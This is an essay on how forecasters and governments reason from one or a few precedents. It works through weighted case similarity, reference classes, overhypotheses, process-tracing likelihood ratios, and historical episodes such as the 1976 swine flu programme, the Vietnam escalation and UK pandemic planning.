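Instead of ruling each case in or out, a forecaster can give it a weight. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory of choice on this idea in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). A remembered case consists of a problem q, an act a that someone chose, and a result r. The value of choosing a in the present problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

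where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone chose a, s(p, q) is the similarity between the two problems, and u(r) is how good the result was. Zero stands for a result that is just satisfactory. The decision-maker picks the act with the highest total and doesn't need probabilities or a list of everything that could happen.

Suppose the government did nothing in two earlier bank runs, which have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the present one and had results worth −6 and −4. Doing nothing then scores 0.9 × (−6) + 0.5 × (−4) = −7.4. The government guaranteed deposits once, in a run with a similarity of 0.5 and a result worth −2, so a guarantee scores −1. Closing every bank for a month scores 0 because nobody has tried it, so it ranks highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler also give a version that averages the results, but an untried act still scores 0. The rule may well describe how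 dissatisfied people come to try something new, but it would be dangerous for a finance ministry to follow it during a bank run.

The same weights are more useful for forecasting. Suppose there are four past runs with weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first two spread. The weighted frequency is 1.4/1.6, or 88%. To see how much evidence this represents, statisticians calculate

effective number of cases = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

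which here is 1.6²/1.08, or about 2.4. The two strongest cases alone are worth about 1.8, so the weak ones add only a little. This figure still assumes that the runs are independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the correction for correlated cases brings it down to about 1.4.

The formula depends only on how evenly the weights are spread, which is a problem for thin records. Four cases with a weight of 0.1 each count as four full cases, although none of them much resembles the present one. The forecaster should also report the plain sum of the weights, which is 0.4 for those four cases and 1.6 for the earlier set. The forecaster can use this sum directly in the Beta formula, with each case counting as a fraction of a case. For the earlier set, a uniform prior gives (1 + 1.4)/(2 + 1.6), or 67%, well below the weighted frequency of 88%.

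Weighting also leaves plenty of room for judgement. If an adviser gives the Soviet case on Allison's list a weight of 1, the recent German case 0.5 and each of the other fourteen 0.1, the weighted rate of war is 41%. Raising the weight of each of those fourteen to 0.3 makes it 63%.

### Do structured comparisons improve forecasts?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people planning a project tend to focus on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out, which makes them too optimistic. Their work led to a remedy called reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster finds similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within that distribution.

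*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use of reference class forecasting, for an Edinburgh tram line in 2004. The planners had forecast a cost of £320 million. Consultants used the record of past projects to calculate that £357 million had a 50% chance of being enough and £400 million an 80% chance. The line opened in 2014, three years late, and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices. The method had raised the estimate, but not nearly enough. A single overrun can't show that the method is badly calibrated, because costs should exceed the 80% figure one time in five.

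Transport planners have many past projects to draw on. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested something closer to the ministry's problem. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked what the parties would decide. The experts listed analogous cases, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions. The researchers took the outcome of the most similar analogy as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement and 28% expected by chance. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may simply have known more, though, and eight conflicts is a small sample.

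In *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012), private-equity investors forecast a return of nearly 30% on a project they were considering, but put the typical return on comparable investments at about 20%. Those with the most optimistic forecasts lowered them after making the comparison. In a second study, weighting several past films by similarity gave better forecasts of film revenues than relying on a single analogy.

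The largest test came from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, report that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over an untrained control group in each of four years. The training taught people to look for comparison classes and to use other techniques, such as averaging different estimates, so the gain can't all be credited to comparison classes. Most of the tournament questions also resolved within months, and many had better base rates than a banking crisis does. Together, these tests give fairly good evidence that structured comparison beats unaided judgement, but little evidence about how well it works with only one or two precedents.

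### Fixing the classes in advance

Since every event belongs to many classes, people can pick the one that suits them. Forecasters call the resulting argument "reference class tennis". An official who wants to guarantee deposits cites the two bank runs that spread, an opponent cites every financial panic on record, and both frequencies are real. An AI decision aid could make this worse, because it can produce a plausible class for either side in seconds, and a user who dislikes the answer can rephrase the question.

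The best approach is to choose several reference classes before looking at the outcomes, write down the rule for including a case in each, and report every result with the number of cases behind it. Some forecasting prompts already include an instruction to start from one reference class, and it would be easy to change that to three. With the invented figures used earlier and a uniform prior, the two bank runs give an estimate of 75%, and all 42 panics pooled give 34%. The official should see both estimates because the gap between them reflects a large part of the ministry's uncertainty.

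Fixing the classes in advance isn't a complete safeguard, because whoever writes the inclusion rules already knows how the rivalries of 1914 ended, and an AI model has been trained on accounts of them. It would help to have one person write the rules from a theory of how runs spread and another apply them. Someone could also shrink the spread in rates by choosing three nearly identical classes, so at least one should be the class that an opponent of the policy would pick. Even then, the spread in rates isn't a confidence interval, because each rate has its own sampling error.

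Sometimes the ministry won't need to settle which class is right. Suppose a guarantee costs £10 billion and would reliably prevent contagion that would cost £50 billion. The guarantee is worth its price if the chance of contagion is above 20%, and the estimates from both classes, 34% and 75%, are above that. If the guarantee cost £25 billion, the threshold would be 50%. The decision would then depend on the choice of class, and the system should tell the official so.

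## When is a single case enough?

The formulas used so far treat every case the same way, whatever it is about. With a uniform prior, one bank run that spread gives a 67% chance that the next one will spread, and one sample of a new metal that melts at 271°C gives a 67% chance that the next sample will melt at that temperature. Chemists would reject the second figure as too low, because one careful measurement makes the next sample's melting point almost certain.

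The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, when in other cases a huge number is not. People accept a chemist's report on a new substance after one good experiment. But Mill wrote that all the black crows ever observed would not outweigh the word of one reliable witness who had caught a grey one. The finance ministry needs to know whether it can generalize from one bank run, as chemists do from one experiment, or whether bank runs vary as crows might.

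### Bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a stack of bags of marbles. You empty several bags and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white. Then you draw one black marble from a new bag. You can be fairly sure that the rest of that bag is black, because you have learned that every bag in the stack holds a single colour. Goodman called this kind of background belief an overhypothesis.

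Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a statistical model can learn one. It works like partial pooling, with bags in place of kinds of crisis. With two colours, the bags' proportions of black marbles come from a common Beta distribution, which the model describes by its average, β, and its number of imaginary cases, α. A small α means that each bag is nearly all one colour, and a large α means that every bag has much the same mixture. After one black marble from a new bag, the chance that the next is black is

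(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

If α is 0.1 and β is 50%, one marble raises the estimate from 50% to 95%. If α is 20 and β is 25%, it raises the estimate from 25% to only 29%.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Kemp and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded from this one person that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Many explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

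This is a good answer to Mill, but it still requires data, because the single marble is informative only in light of all the marbles from the other bags. Suppose each country is a bag and each bank run a marble. If twenty countries had each had several runs, and in every country either all of them spread or none did, one run in a new country would nearly settle whether runs spread there. Few countries have had several comparable runs, so an overhypothesis about contagion would itself be based on little evidence. The method works better for features that the law fixes. If the central bank lawfully lent to a failing bank over one weekend, it can do so again unless the law has changed.

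### Bismuth and wax

Mill thought that anyone who could say when a single case is enough "has solved the problem of induction". Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, addresses the question by comparing two arguments of the same form. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all of them do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all of them do. Only the first is safe, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

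Norton concludes that no universal rule separates good generalisations from bad ones. Each good one is justified by some fact about its own subject, which he summarises as "All induction is local." For example, samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, but sulphur has several forms that melt at different temperatures. Someone who knew only the rule about elements would get sulphur wrong, and would need to learn more chemistry rather than improve the rule.

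A single bank run seems a poor basis for predicting others, because the term covers both a rush by frightened savers and a quiet withdrawal by professional lenders. Narrower descriptions are easier to generalize from. For example, if two banks hold the same bonds and must report them at market prices, and one bank's forced sale lowers the price, the other's reported assets will fall. That prediction hardly requires a precedent, because it follows from how the accounts work.

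But officials often don't know the relevant fact. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, argues that reasoning by analogy commonly leads to such a fact rather than starting from it. Bartha agrees that Norton's theory fits Galileo, who saw bright points on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that they were mountain tops, as on earth. Galileo had independent reason to think that light behaves the same way in both places. Nineteenth-century physicists who compared the light given off by hydrogen to the sound of a tuning fork had no independent reason to think the two had anything in common, and were trying to find out whether they did. Officials in a crisis are usually in the physicists' position, because they are trying to find out whether this run works like the last one.

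### Stating the link

Bartha's own account requires less than an established fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) summarises it as two conditions for a good argument from analogy. The person making the argument must state how the shared features were connected to the outcome in the earlier case, and there must be no known difference that would break this connection in the new case.

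Looking for structural similarity is not enough, because a feature that both cases share can count against the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the analogy gives better support for life on ancient Mars because freezing hinders life.

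Suppose an earlier bank run spread despite generous deposit insurance. Other things being equal, contagion is more likely in a country with no insurance, even though a country with equally generous insurance matches the precedent more closely. An AI decision aid that ranked precedents by overall resemblance would wrongly treat the earlier run as stronger evidence of contagion in the insured country.

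An analogy that meets both conditions still proves little. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a compound chemically similar to morphine made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed it. The analogy was a good reason to run the tests, but the tests were still needed. Bartha claims only that such an argument makes a conclusion plausible, meaning worth investigating, not that it fixes a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even this may be too permissive. For the ministry, a well-made analogy with one earlier run is a reason to take contagion seriously, but it can't supply a figure like 75%.

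### Evidence from inside one case

Stating the link requires knowing why the earlier run spread. Political scientists try to answer such questions by process tracing, which means looking within a single case for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, while failing weakens it only somewhat. A doubly decisive test confirms an explanation that passes and eliminates one that fails, while a straw-in-the-wind test can do neither.

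The tests are easier to use as likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a second bank collapsed a few days after the first. Either news of the first collapse frightened the second bank's depositors ("panic"), or the second bank held the same bad bonds as the first ("shared losses"). Assume that exactly one explanation is right and that each starts with a 50% probability. The percentages here are invented.

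| Test | Evidence | Chance if shared losses | Chance if panic | Shared losses, if found | Shared losses, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A newspaper blamed the bonds | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | The second bank's books list a large holding of the bonds | 99% | 40% | 71% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | Large lenders withdrew before the news broke | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
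| Doubly decisive | Other banks with the bonds lost deposits, and banks without them did not | 90% | 2% | 98% | 9% |

The smoking gun has a likelihood ratio of 30, so one line in the payment records is nearly enough to settle the question. Even an official who thought shared losses only 10% likely would raise that estimate to 77%. Two bank runs raised the sceptical adviser's estimate only from 10% to 25%, though on a different question.

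The evidence is strong mainly because of the 1%, the number the official is least likely to know. If leaks are common and the true figure is 5%, the ratio drops to 6 and the estimate to 86%. Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, partly because the choice of test can depend on what the researcher already knows. According to a 2019 addendum, later work treats the tests as points on a continuous scale, and rival explanations need not exclude one another. Panic and shared losses could easily have worked together, in which case the table's arithmetic no longer applies as it stands.

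A single case can contain plenty of evidence about why an event happened, but it is only one data point for estimating how often such events happen.

### What one case can prove

If a run spread from even one bank whose deposits were insured, then insurance does not always stop contagion. One case is enough to show this, provided the record is accurate. Selection bias does not weaken the proof, because the run happened regardless of how many other runs historians ignored.

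A single success shows that a safeguard can work, but doesn't guarantee that it will work again. Even a record with no failures doesn't prove that failure is impossible, just as Europeans' having seen only white swans didn't prove that all swans were white.

One case shows that contagion can happen, which gives the ministry reason to stop planning as if it couldn't and to look for how the safeguard failed. An AI decision aid can say this firmly on the strength of one precedent. It should not be as firm about the rate of contagion, which could still be almost anything, so the ministry can't judge from one case whether a guarantee is worth its price.

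### A virus and the public

Records of a single earlier outbreak can be a better guide to some features of a pandemic than to others. Suppose a health ministry has good records of one earlier outbreak of the same virus. How long people stay infectious, and whether they can pass the virus on before they feel ill, will probably be similar this time because they depend mainly on biology. The number of people they meet could change more, since it depends on fear, trust in the government, the weather and whether employers pay sick leave.

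The most quoted number in an outbreak mixes the two. At the start, when almost nobody is immune, the average number of people whom each patient infects is roughly

contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

In an invented example, each person infected in an earlier outbreak met 10 people a day, had a 5% chance of infecting each contact, and was infectious for 5 days, so each case caused an average of 2.5 new ones. If the biology is the same in a new outbreak but frightened people meet only 4 others a day, the average is 1.0 and the outbreak barely grows. If they are tired of restrictions and meet 12, it is 3.0. An adviser who copied 2.5 from the precedent would have treated the number of contacts as part of the biology. It is better to carry over the 5% and the 5 days and get a new figure for contacts.

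Even the biological part needs checking, because a virus can mutate, much as sulphur can take another form. The chance of infection per contact also depends partly on behaviour, since masks lower it.

A single case can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. One well-documented infection from somebody with no symptoms proves that checking travellers for fever can miss carriers. It doesn't show whether such infections are 1% of the total or half of it, and the usefulness of fever checks depends on that share.

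### Explanations invented afterwards

One objection to relying on mechanisms is that people who know how a crisis ended can always find a causal story to explain it. If the second bank had survived, commentators would have explained its survival just as confidently. An AI decision aid can write a fluent account of either outcome, so the fluency of an account is not evidence that it is true.

Likelihood ratios help a little, because using them requires estimating how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were false. Fairfield and Charman (2022), in *Iterative Research*, say that attention to these ratios guards against common forms of confirmation bias, and that "Occam factors", which penalise flexible explanations, help to control explanations made up to fit the evidence. Suppose "confidence collapsed" fits ten different orders in which the banks could have failed, and assigns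 each a 10% chance. An explanation based on bond holdings assigns 80% to the order that actually occurred, so it is favoured by a ratio of 8. But if someone picked bond holdings from ten equally plausible factors after seeing which fitted best, that explanation should start with only a tenth of the probability it would otherwise have, which more than cancels its advantage.

The better reply is that a mechanism must predict something else that somebody can check. Norton gives the example of a lamp that won't light. Replacing the bulb is a good test of whether it had burnt out, because a new bulb is very unlikely to fix any other fault. The physicists who compared hydrogen to a tuning fork met this requirement, even though they were wrong. Their analogy predicted that the frequencies of hydrogen's light would be in whole-number ratios. They looked for such ratios, and the approach failed.

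The shared-losses explanation also makes a prediction of this kind. Other banks that held the bonds should have lost deposits in the same week, while banks without them should not have, even on the same street. An AI decision aid that offers shared losses as the lesson of the earlier run should state this prediction before anyone retrieves the deposit figures. If the figures match the prediction, the ministry still has to find out which of its own banks hold similar bonds, but supervisors may be able to tell it by Monday morning.

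## How have governments been misled by their last crisis?

Officials who have just been through a crisis seldom check the lesson they drew from it against new evidence, and a single crisis is consistent with far more lessons than most people would guess.

### Counting the lessons

Suppose the ministry describes its first bank run, which spread, by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the bank was regional, whether it had insured deposits and whether the trouble began on a Friday. The ministry wants a rule of the form "whenever these features hold, a run spreads", and it can include or leave out each of the ten features. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules, from "runs always spread" to a rule that lists all ten features, and all of them fit the case.

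If a second run also spread and shares five of the ten features with the first, a rule that covers both runs can mention only those five, which leaves 2⁵, or 32, possible rules. One of them may still be "Runs that begin on a Friday spread."

If a new run shares seven features with the first, 128 of the original 1,024 rules predict that it will spread, and the other 896 don't apply to it. Nothing about the first run shows which rule to trust. Overfitting means drawing a rule from accidental features of the cases at hand, so that it fails on new ones. An AI decision aid could present any of the 1,024 rules as the lesson of the first run and add a plausible reason for it.

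Some further cases narrow the list of rules much more than others. A second run that spread is most useful when it differs greatly from the first, since one that shares nine features with the first leaves 512 rules, while one that shares only two leaves 4. A run that stayed contained is most useful when it closely resembles the first. It refutes every rule that covers it, so one that shares nine features eliminates 512 rules, and all the remaining rules mention the one feature that differed.

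The count exaggerates the problem in one way, because it includes the Friday rule, which no supervisor would take seriously. But it also understates the problem, because it doesn't allow for exceptions. Real rules have exceptions, so a single contained run wouldn't strictly refute any of them.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one man died after going on an overnight hike while ill. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and that hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. By March, however, investigators had found no case of swine flu passing between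 people anywhere else in the world.

The National Academy of Sciences' *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Harvey Fineberg and Richard Neustadt, reconstructs what happened next. Neustadt later worked with Ernest May on listing likenesses and differences. Many influenza experts expected a pandemic whenever the virus's surface proteins changed sharply, as they had in 1957 and 1968. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading specialist, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, "at intervals of exactly eleven years". Three dates give only two intervals, which are weak evidence of a cycle even when they are equal. The next worldwide outbreaks began in 1977 and 2009, after gaps of nine and 32 years.

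The CDC's advisory committee met on March 10. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure aloud. Few expected anything as deadly as 1918, since doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims, and the virus had been mild when last seen in the 1920s. One member, Reuel Stallones, summed up the case for acting: a new strain was passing between people, a pandemic had always followed in the past (though this was based on only a handful of pandemics), and for the first time there was time to vaccinate everyone.

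The warning became more certain as it moved up the government. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had treated two uncertain events, a pandemic and a death rate like that of 1918, as settled. If each had a chance of between 2% and 20%, the chance of both was between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25.

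Memories of 1918 seem to have had considerable influence. When Mathews's staff first heard about the virus, their meeting turned into an exchange of stories about 1918. The assistant secretary for health had grown up hearing his father's accounts of it, and Mathews gave President Gerald Ford a new history of that pandemic.

Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole population. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme on December 16, after Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, appeared to be unusually common among those vaccinated.

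While they don't blame the officials for taking the threat seriously, Neustadt and Fineberg criticise Sencer's memo, mainly for combining two decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks because they grew the vaccine in eggs, but the government could have decided months later whether to inject it. The CDC's staff argued against waiting because a vaccine takes two weeks to work, and air travellers might carry the virus across the country in less time than that. The worry was reasonable, but the committee never debated it properly. One member asked what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine rather than injecting it, and got no answer.

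Thirty years later, Sencer and his CDC colleague Millar defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that $137 million was little compared with the cost of a pandemic. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves "serious question and debate". They also say that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918, which is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo. The memo, as Neustadt and Fineberg quote it, lists the link with 1918 and its 450,000 American deaths as its second fact.

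### Munich and Korea in Vietnam

In July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would increase its forces in South Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. His administration had repeatedly discussed two earlier crises. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and he invaded Poland within a year. In Korea in 1950, the United States sent troops to stop a communist invasion of the South. They saved the South, but China entered the war when American forces approached its border.

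In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argues that comparisons with past crises shape leaders' thinking. They help a leader to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response, and then to assess how likely that response is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. The comparison with Munich made the stakes in Vietnam seem higher, because it implied that giving way would lead to a bigger war. The comparison with Korea implied that American troops could hold the South, but also that attacking the North too hard might bring in China. Together they favoured Johnson's decision to send more troops and step up the bombing gradually without invading the North.

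George Ball, the under secretary of state, had set out the differences between Korea and Vietnam in a long memo in October 1964. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend, and an enemy that had sent a large army across a border. South Vietnam had one unstable government after another, and many of the guerrillas were South Vietnamese. Ball preferred a different precedent, the French defeat by Vietnamese communists at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memo arguing that France's experience didn't apply. So officials listed likenesses and differences, at least on paper, and still chose the comparison that led to defeat. By 1968 more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam. About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war, which North Vietnam won in 1975.

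Munich and Korea were not independent evidence either. President Harry Truman had compared the invasion of South Korea with the aggression of the 1930s, so part of the lesson drawn from Korea came from Munich. Hal Brands and Jeremi Suri, in an essay in History & Policy (2016), say that the Munich analogy badly distorted American policy in Vietnam but arguably served Truman well in 1950. Many rules fit both Munich and Korea, from "resist aggression early" to the narrower "resist aggression early when a regular army threatens a recognised border". Johnson's advisers would have had much less reason to apply the narrower rule to South Vietnam.

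### Reasons or excuses?

Leaders may also choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. If they usually do this, better precedents won't lead to better decisions. During the Suez crisis of 1956, British prime minister Anthony Eden wrote to President Eisenhower comparing Egypt's seizure of the canal with Hitler's early moves. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, treats the letter as a deliberate attempt to win American support, and argues that such uses have become more common since the attacks of September 2001. Brands and Suri say that for every case in which policymakers seem to want to learn from history, there is another in which they seem to use it to justify a decision already made. They also note that people can draw opposite lessons from the same episode. In the early 1990s, people cited the outbreak of war in 1914 as a reason both to stay out of the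 Balkans and to intervene there quickly.

Khong's answer relies on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. Officials used the comparisons in private as well as in public, whereas a president who only wanted to sell the war to the public would have needed Munich only for speeches. Korea also helps to explain details of the policy that had little public appeal, such as its restraint towards the North. This is good evidence, though not conclusive, because officials also have to persuade one another and can use secret memos to do it.

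Eden may well have believed what he wrote. He had been a leading politician in the 1930s, and Mumford cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that leaders tend to draw on events they experienced firsthand. Separating belief from advocacy would require a measure of leaders' experience that doesn't depend on what they say about it.

### What central bankers lived through

Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, constructed such a measure for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They calculated the inflation forecast that each member would make using only the inflation of his or her own lifetime. In simplified form, the forecast is

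m + φ × (current inflation − m)

where m is the long-run average and φ, a number usually between 0 and 1, measures how long departures from the average tend to last. Both come from that member's lifetime. If inflation is now 3% and φ is 0.5, a member whose m is 5% would forecast 4%, and one whose m is 2% would forecast 2.5%.

The researchers then used votes from March 1951 to January 2014 to compare members at the same meeting, who had the same economic data. A lifetime forecast that was higher by one standard deviation, the typical difference within a meeting, made a member about a third more likely to dissent in favour of higher interest rates and about a third less likely to dissent in favour of lower ones. Dissents are uncommon, so these are changes to a small probability. In their speeches, members with higher lifetime forecasts also sounded more worried about inflation.

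The members' own published forecasts show the effect more directly. The Federal Reserve's staff prepare an inflation forecast for each meeting, and members adjust it towards what their own experience suggests, giving that experience a weight of roughly 37%. If the staff expect 2% and a member's experience suggests 4%, the member will forecast about 2.7%. Earlier research by Christina and David Romer found that members' adjustments made the staff forecast less accurate. Malmendier and colleagues roughly estimate that interest rates in the 2000s would often have been half a point to a full point lower if members had relied on the staff forecast alone.

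The researchers think the votes are better explained by changed beliefs than by a stronger dislike of inflation among members who suffered from it, because members' stated forecasts move as well as their votes. The members lived through the inflation before they voted, so they can't have made up that experience to justify their votes. Ignorance is also an unlikely cause, since these are professional economists and bankers with the whole historical record available. Earlier research had found similar effects among investors, flood insurance customers and lenders in eighteenth-century Amsterdam. The study doesn't show that any member had a particular crisis in mind, so it supports Khong's view only indirectly.

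### Inflation feared, then underestimated

Central bankers who remembered the 1970s had learned to raise interest rates before inflation appeared. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel argues in *Fighting the Last Inflation War* (Project Syndicate, 2022) that some of them held to this lesson for too long. The European Central Bank raised rates in July 2008, as the financial crisis was building, and again in 2011. Sweden's central bank made much the same mistake. In 2010, when US unemployment was above 9%, 24 economists, academics and fund managers warned the Federal Reserve that its bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation", but the inflation they feared didn't come. The Federal Reserve raised rates from 2016 to 2018 as unemployment fell below 4%, but saw very little of the inflation it had expected.

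By 2021 many central bankers had concluded that they could let the economy run hot at little risk. Governments had spent heavily during the pandemic, and demand was recovering faster than supply. US inflation reached 7%, a 40-year high, by the end of the year, but the Federal Reserve didn't raise rates until March 2022.

Nearly all of the more than one hundred monthly figures on unemployment and inflation from the decade after 2008 came from economies recovering slowly from the same slump, so they were worth little more than one case for forecasting inflation. Gopinath (2023), in *Crisis and Monetary Policy*, explains that most forecasts built on that experience, including the International Monetary Fund's, greatly underpredicted the later surge in inflation. One likely reason is that falling unemployment has little effect on inflation when an economy has plenty of spare capacity, but a much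 larger effect when it doesn't. Frankel makes a similar point and says it required no new economic theory, because textbooks already covered how prices rise when demand exceeds supply.

The "last war" explanation only partly accounts for the delay. Forbes (2025), in *Fighting Inflation after the Pandemic*, lists caution after the post-2008 stagnation as one of several reasons, along with poor forecasts, a belief that the surge would be temporary, and promises that central banks had already made about future policy. Some of these also had roots in the previous decade. In 2020 the Federal Reserve had written a lesson from that decade into its policy framework, which allowed inflation to exceed its target for a time after years below it. Forbes thinks that this made it harder to act early.

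How much harm the delay did is also open to dispute. US prices rose 17% in the four years from March 2021, about 8 percentage points more than they would have at the target rate. But inflation then fell with almost no loss of output, which many prominent economists had thought impossible. Forbes warns central banks not to treat this success as a model, because the public's confidence in low inflation helped bring inflation down and is now weaker.

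### Britain's influenza plan

Before COVID-19, British ministers were told that the chance of an influenza pandemic in any year was 3%, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century". The figure appears in the *Module 1 report* (2024) of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry into the country's preparedness and response. With only three pandemics in 100 years, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 160 years to one in 12. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Counting from 1900 leaves out the 1889 pandemic, the first in the Inquiry's own table of past outbreaks, which may have been caused by influenza or by a coronavirus, the family that includes the COVID-19 virus.

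Planners made a larger mistake in how they described the threats. The government's risk assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, while any other new disease killed 200. Planners had based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774. Britain had four cases and no deaths.

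In planners' scenarios, influenza outbreaks were therefore always vast and other outbreaks always small, so nobody planned for a virus that was neither influenza nor easy to contain. The expert committee whose advice informed the SARS scenario had been more careful. It called a new disease likely, but added that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". Officials dropped this clear statement of low confidence when they turned the advice into a figure of 200 deaths.

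The influenza precedent also affected Britain's response to COVID-19. Planners assumed that a pandemic would infect most people whatever the government did, so the 2011 national strategy aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. They gave little thought to stopping the spread, and Britain had no testing and contact tracing system that it could expand quickly. In 2020 the government virtually abandoned the strategy and ordered people to stay at home, a measure it had never properly examined. By June 2023 official figures put deaths involving COVID-19 at more than 225,000.

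Officials told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that they couldn't plan for everything and lacked the staff to work through many scenarios. Several witnesses and departments called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. The Inquiry rejected this because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It accepted that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable threat of this kind, and that no country could have been fully ready for an unknown virus on such a scale. Its criticism was that planners had no good reason to leave a coronavirus pandemic out of their scenarios, not that they should have known one was coming.

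### When the last crisis was a good guide

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, had spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression. In the early 1930s the Federal Reserve had let thousands of banks fail and the money supply shrink by about a third. In 2008 it lent heavily to financial firms, cut interest rates almost to zero and began buying bonds. US unemployment peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in 1933. According to Frankel, economists broadly agree that this response was fully justified. Central bankers in 2008 could have drawn on the 1930s or the 1970s, and those who drew on the 1930s did better.

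Even so, the 1930s were an imperfect guide. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen argues in *Hall of Mirrors* (2015) that accounts of the Depression centred on ordinary banks, which led officials to underestimate the danger from other kinds of lender. One of these was Lehman Brothers, an investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 turned the crisis into a panic.

SARS, which misled British planners, seems to have helped governments in East Asia. After SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan, the government set up a central command for epidemics. On 31 December 2019 Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, where COVID-19 first appeared, and it recorded only seven deaths from the disease in 2020. After a serious outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency.

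Closed borders may explain much of Taiwan's success, since New Zealand also kept deaths very low in 2020 with almost no experience of SARS. SARS could mislead governments in Asia too, because infection without symptoms was rare in SARS but common in COVID-19, which made fever checks less useful. But Britain and Taiwan also drew different lessons from SARS. Britain used it to estimate how large an outbreak would be, which one past outbreak can't show. Taiwan built the means to detect a new coronavirus because SARS had proved that one could cross the border and kill people, a lesson that didn't depend on the next outbreak being the same size.

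### Could anyone have known beforehand?

In most of these episodes somebody could have checked, before the decision, whether the present resembled the precedent in the way that mattered.

| Decision | Precedent | What people could check at the time |
|---|---|---|
| US escalation in Vietnam, 1965 | Munich and Korea | South Vietnam had no stable government to defend |
| US mass vaccination, 1976 | Influenza in 1918 | The virus had not appeared outside Fort Dix |
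| European rate rises, 2008–11 | Inflation in the 1970s | Economies were weak |
| Late US rate rises, 2021–22 | Low inflation after 2008 | Demand was outrunning supply |
| UK pandemic plans up to 2019 | Past influenza, and SARS | Nothing ruled out a more contagious coronavirus |
| US rate cuts and lending, 2008 | The 1930s | Lenders were failing and credit was shrinking |
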